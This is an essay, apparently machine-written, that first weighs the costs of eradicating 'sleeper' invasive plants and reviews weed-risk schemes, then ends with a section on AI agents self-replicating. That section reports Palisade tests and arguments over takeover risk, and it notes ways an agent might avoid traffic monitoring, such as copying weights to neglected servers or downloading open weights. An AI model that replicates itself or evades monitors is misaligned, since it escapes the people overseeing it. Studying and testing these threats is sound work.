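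Removing a species before it spreads can be worthwhile even when the chance of spread is low, as long as the damage from an invasion is large compared with the cost of preventing it. Suppose that removing a small population costs $100,000 and always works. Removing 1,000 species that have been quiet for 40 years would cost $100 million and prevent about 14 invasions, or roughly $7 million for each. This would be well worth the money if a typical invasion does $50 million of damage, but not if it does $1 million.

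Delay weakens the case for the programme somewhat. If the average remaining wait is 40 years and future damage counts for 3% less each year, a dollar of eventual damage is worth about 45 cents today. An invasion would then have to cause nearly $16 million of damage to justify the programme. Resources' *Examining the benefits of invasive species prevention*, a theoretical analysis of invasive pests, similarly finds that invaders with short lags have the most severe impacts, other things being equal. A manager with a limited budget therefore has good reason to deal with short-lag invaders first.

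These sums also leave out the harm that removal can do. Spraying or digging out 986 harmless species would damage other plants and take staff time, and gardeners and farmers value many of the species. Crooks's principle would be far too expensive as a rule for deciding what to eradicate, but it is much easier to defend as a rule about what to assume. Recording where a species grows, checking it every few years and not planting more of it all cost far less than eradication, and they keep the option of acting later.

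People also control some triggers. Spear and colleagues mention water levels and fire, which managers often regulate, and suggest planning them to avoid setting off an outbreak. On Santa Cruz Island, for instance, a manager who knew about the sparse fennel could have dealt with it before removing the livestock.

### Sleepers in weed-risk schemes

In UC Davis' *Invasive Plant Time Bombs*, Mohsen Mesgaran, senior author on the nine-region study, says that most models for assessing invasion risk don't account for a lag phase, and that people are more likely to ignore a plant the longer it stays dormant. On the figures above, about 986 of 1,000 species do not go on to spread explosively, so Mesgaran's phrase for the quiet period, "the calm before the storm", goes too far as a general description.

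A weed-ranking scheme in New South Wales shows how a sensible procedure can leave out plants in a lag phase. In *Prioritising weed species based on their ability to impact on biodiversity*, Downey, Scanlon and Hosking began with all 1,665 naturalised plants in the state. They first excluded species that were not known to be invasive, grew in only a few places or were not environmental weeds, which left 340. This saves a great deal of work when ranking the weeds that threaten native species now. But a plant in a lag phase is likely to fail one or both of the first two tests, so a separate scheme is needed to find it.

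Australia has made two national lists to identify such plants. Weeds Australia's *Weed species targeted for national eradication* describes both. An alert list from 2001 named 28 environmental weeds that had a limited distribution, could become a serious threat and seemed possible to eradicate or contain. In 2006 a government research bureau chose 17 agricultural "sleeper weeds" as priorities for eradication. The term applies much the same idea as sleeper populations, but to whole species.

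Only four species appear on both lists, partly because one list concerned nature and the other farming. Governments no longer formally use the alert list, although control work continues on some of its species. Neither list includes any of the six weeds that Australia is now trying to eradicate nationally, possibly because those weeds already had their own programmes. A list of sleepers is of little use unless someone funds the work through decades in which nothing seems to happen.

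Deciding which sleeper weeds to eradicate involves more than estimating their chance of spread. Cunningham, Barry and colleagues (2004), in *A Framework for Prioritizing Sleeper Weeds for Eradication*, set out quantitative ways to find those for which eradication is both desirable and feasible. *Does global change increase the success of biological invaders?* summarizes their work and gives two examples, the thorny shrub *Mimosa pigra* and pampas grass, which were both in Australia for decades before they became weeds of national concern. According to the same summary, probably only a small proportion of introduced plants could become invasive.

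Schemes elsewhere concentrate on deciding where to look first. Williams and Newfield developed a scoring system for New Zealand because the conservation department could not control every new weed. It covers the earliest stages of invasion and scores a plant on its history elsewhere, the weediness of its relatives and its likely effects on native vegetation. The Victorian Government's *Environmental weed risk screen for Victoria* applies to newly detected plants and to those known for some time but never assessed, a group likely to include many sleepers.

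Even an imperfect screen can make it affordable to remove species as a precaution. Suppose a screen flags 80% of future invaders and wrongly flags 10% of harmless species. Applied to 1,000 quiet plant species, it would flag about 11 future invaders and 99 harmless species. Although nine out of ten flagged species would be harmless, removing all 110 at $100,000 each would cost about $1 million for each invasion prevented, compared with $7 million if all 1,000 were removed without screening.

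Such accuracy may not be possible with sleepers. Osunkoya and colleagues found that lag time was a poor predictor of how widely a weed had spread, and concluded that studying past invasions offers little hope of identifying future weeds. A plant's record in other countries is probably more useful, but mainly when it includes a serious invasion, which shows that the species is capable of one. Decades of harmless growth elsewhere may only mean that the trigger hasn't occurred there either.

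### Two readings of the AI record

People who find the AI record reassuring usually point to the obstacles agents still face. Jeff Watkins, an AI executive quoted by Live Science, argued in May that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small computer worm. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic, and a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos would need too many resources to replicate. The agents in Palisade's tests also had instructions to replicate and the tools to do so.

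The traffic argument is strongest where somebody monitors the traffic. One agent in the tests copied about 119 gigabytes, which takes some 16 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A bank's security team might well notice that, but the owner of a neglected server might not. An agent running an open-weight model could also download the weights from a public site, as thousands of people do. Smaller models with the same abilities would weaken the argument further.

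Other sceptics blame the developers. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), the computer scientist Vishal Misra says that the agents did exactly what developers had trained them to do and that the security around them was extremely lax. If Misra is right, better security could prevent many such incidents, but it would not stop a criminal from releasing agents on purpose.

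Those who find the record alarming put more weight on how it is changing. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, another expert in the Live Science article, dismissed the self-replicating agent as a worm with a planner attached, but thought the trend was new. OpenAI's models had improved as well as Anthropic's, with their success rate rising from 0% to 33% in a year. METR (2024) had already concluded that there seemed to be no decisive barriers to rogue agents multiplying into the thousands or millions. Sourbut thinks people who don't distinguish between kinds of rogue activity may overreact to some and be complacent about others.

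Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the boldest forecast. He wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. The quiet since then is not evidence against this, because the range he gave doesn't begin until March 2027. A quiet 2027 would not refute the forecast either, because he wrote only that a takeover could happen.

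A rising score on vulnerable machines doesn't measure survival in the wild either. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, reports Anthropic's warning that self-replicating AI is coming soon but considers the threat less novel than it seems. Security teams have decades of experience with worms, and some of their defences should work no matter what does the planning.

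The two readings differ mainly over whether the next model will meet the same obstacles as the last. Waiting is a poor way to find out, because fast growth would leave little warning. Researchers could test this directly by letting agents try to keep copies running on an isolated network while a skilled team tries to find and remove them. They could repeat the test with each new model before its release. Nuñez and colleagues tested pines in a similar way by growing seedlings in soil with and without the right fungi, instead of waiting for the fungi to cross the island.
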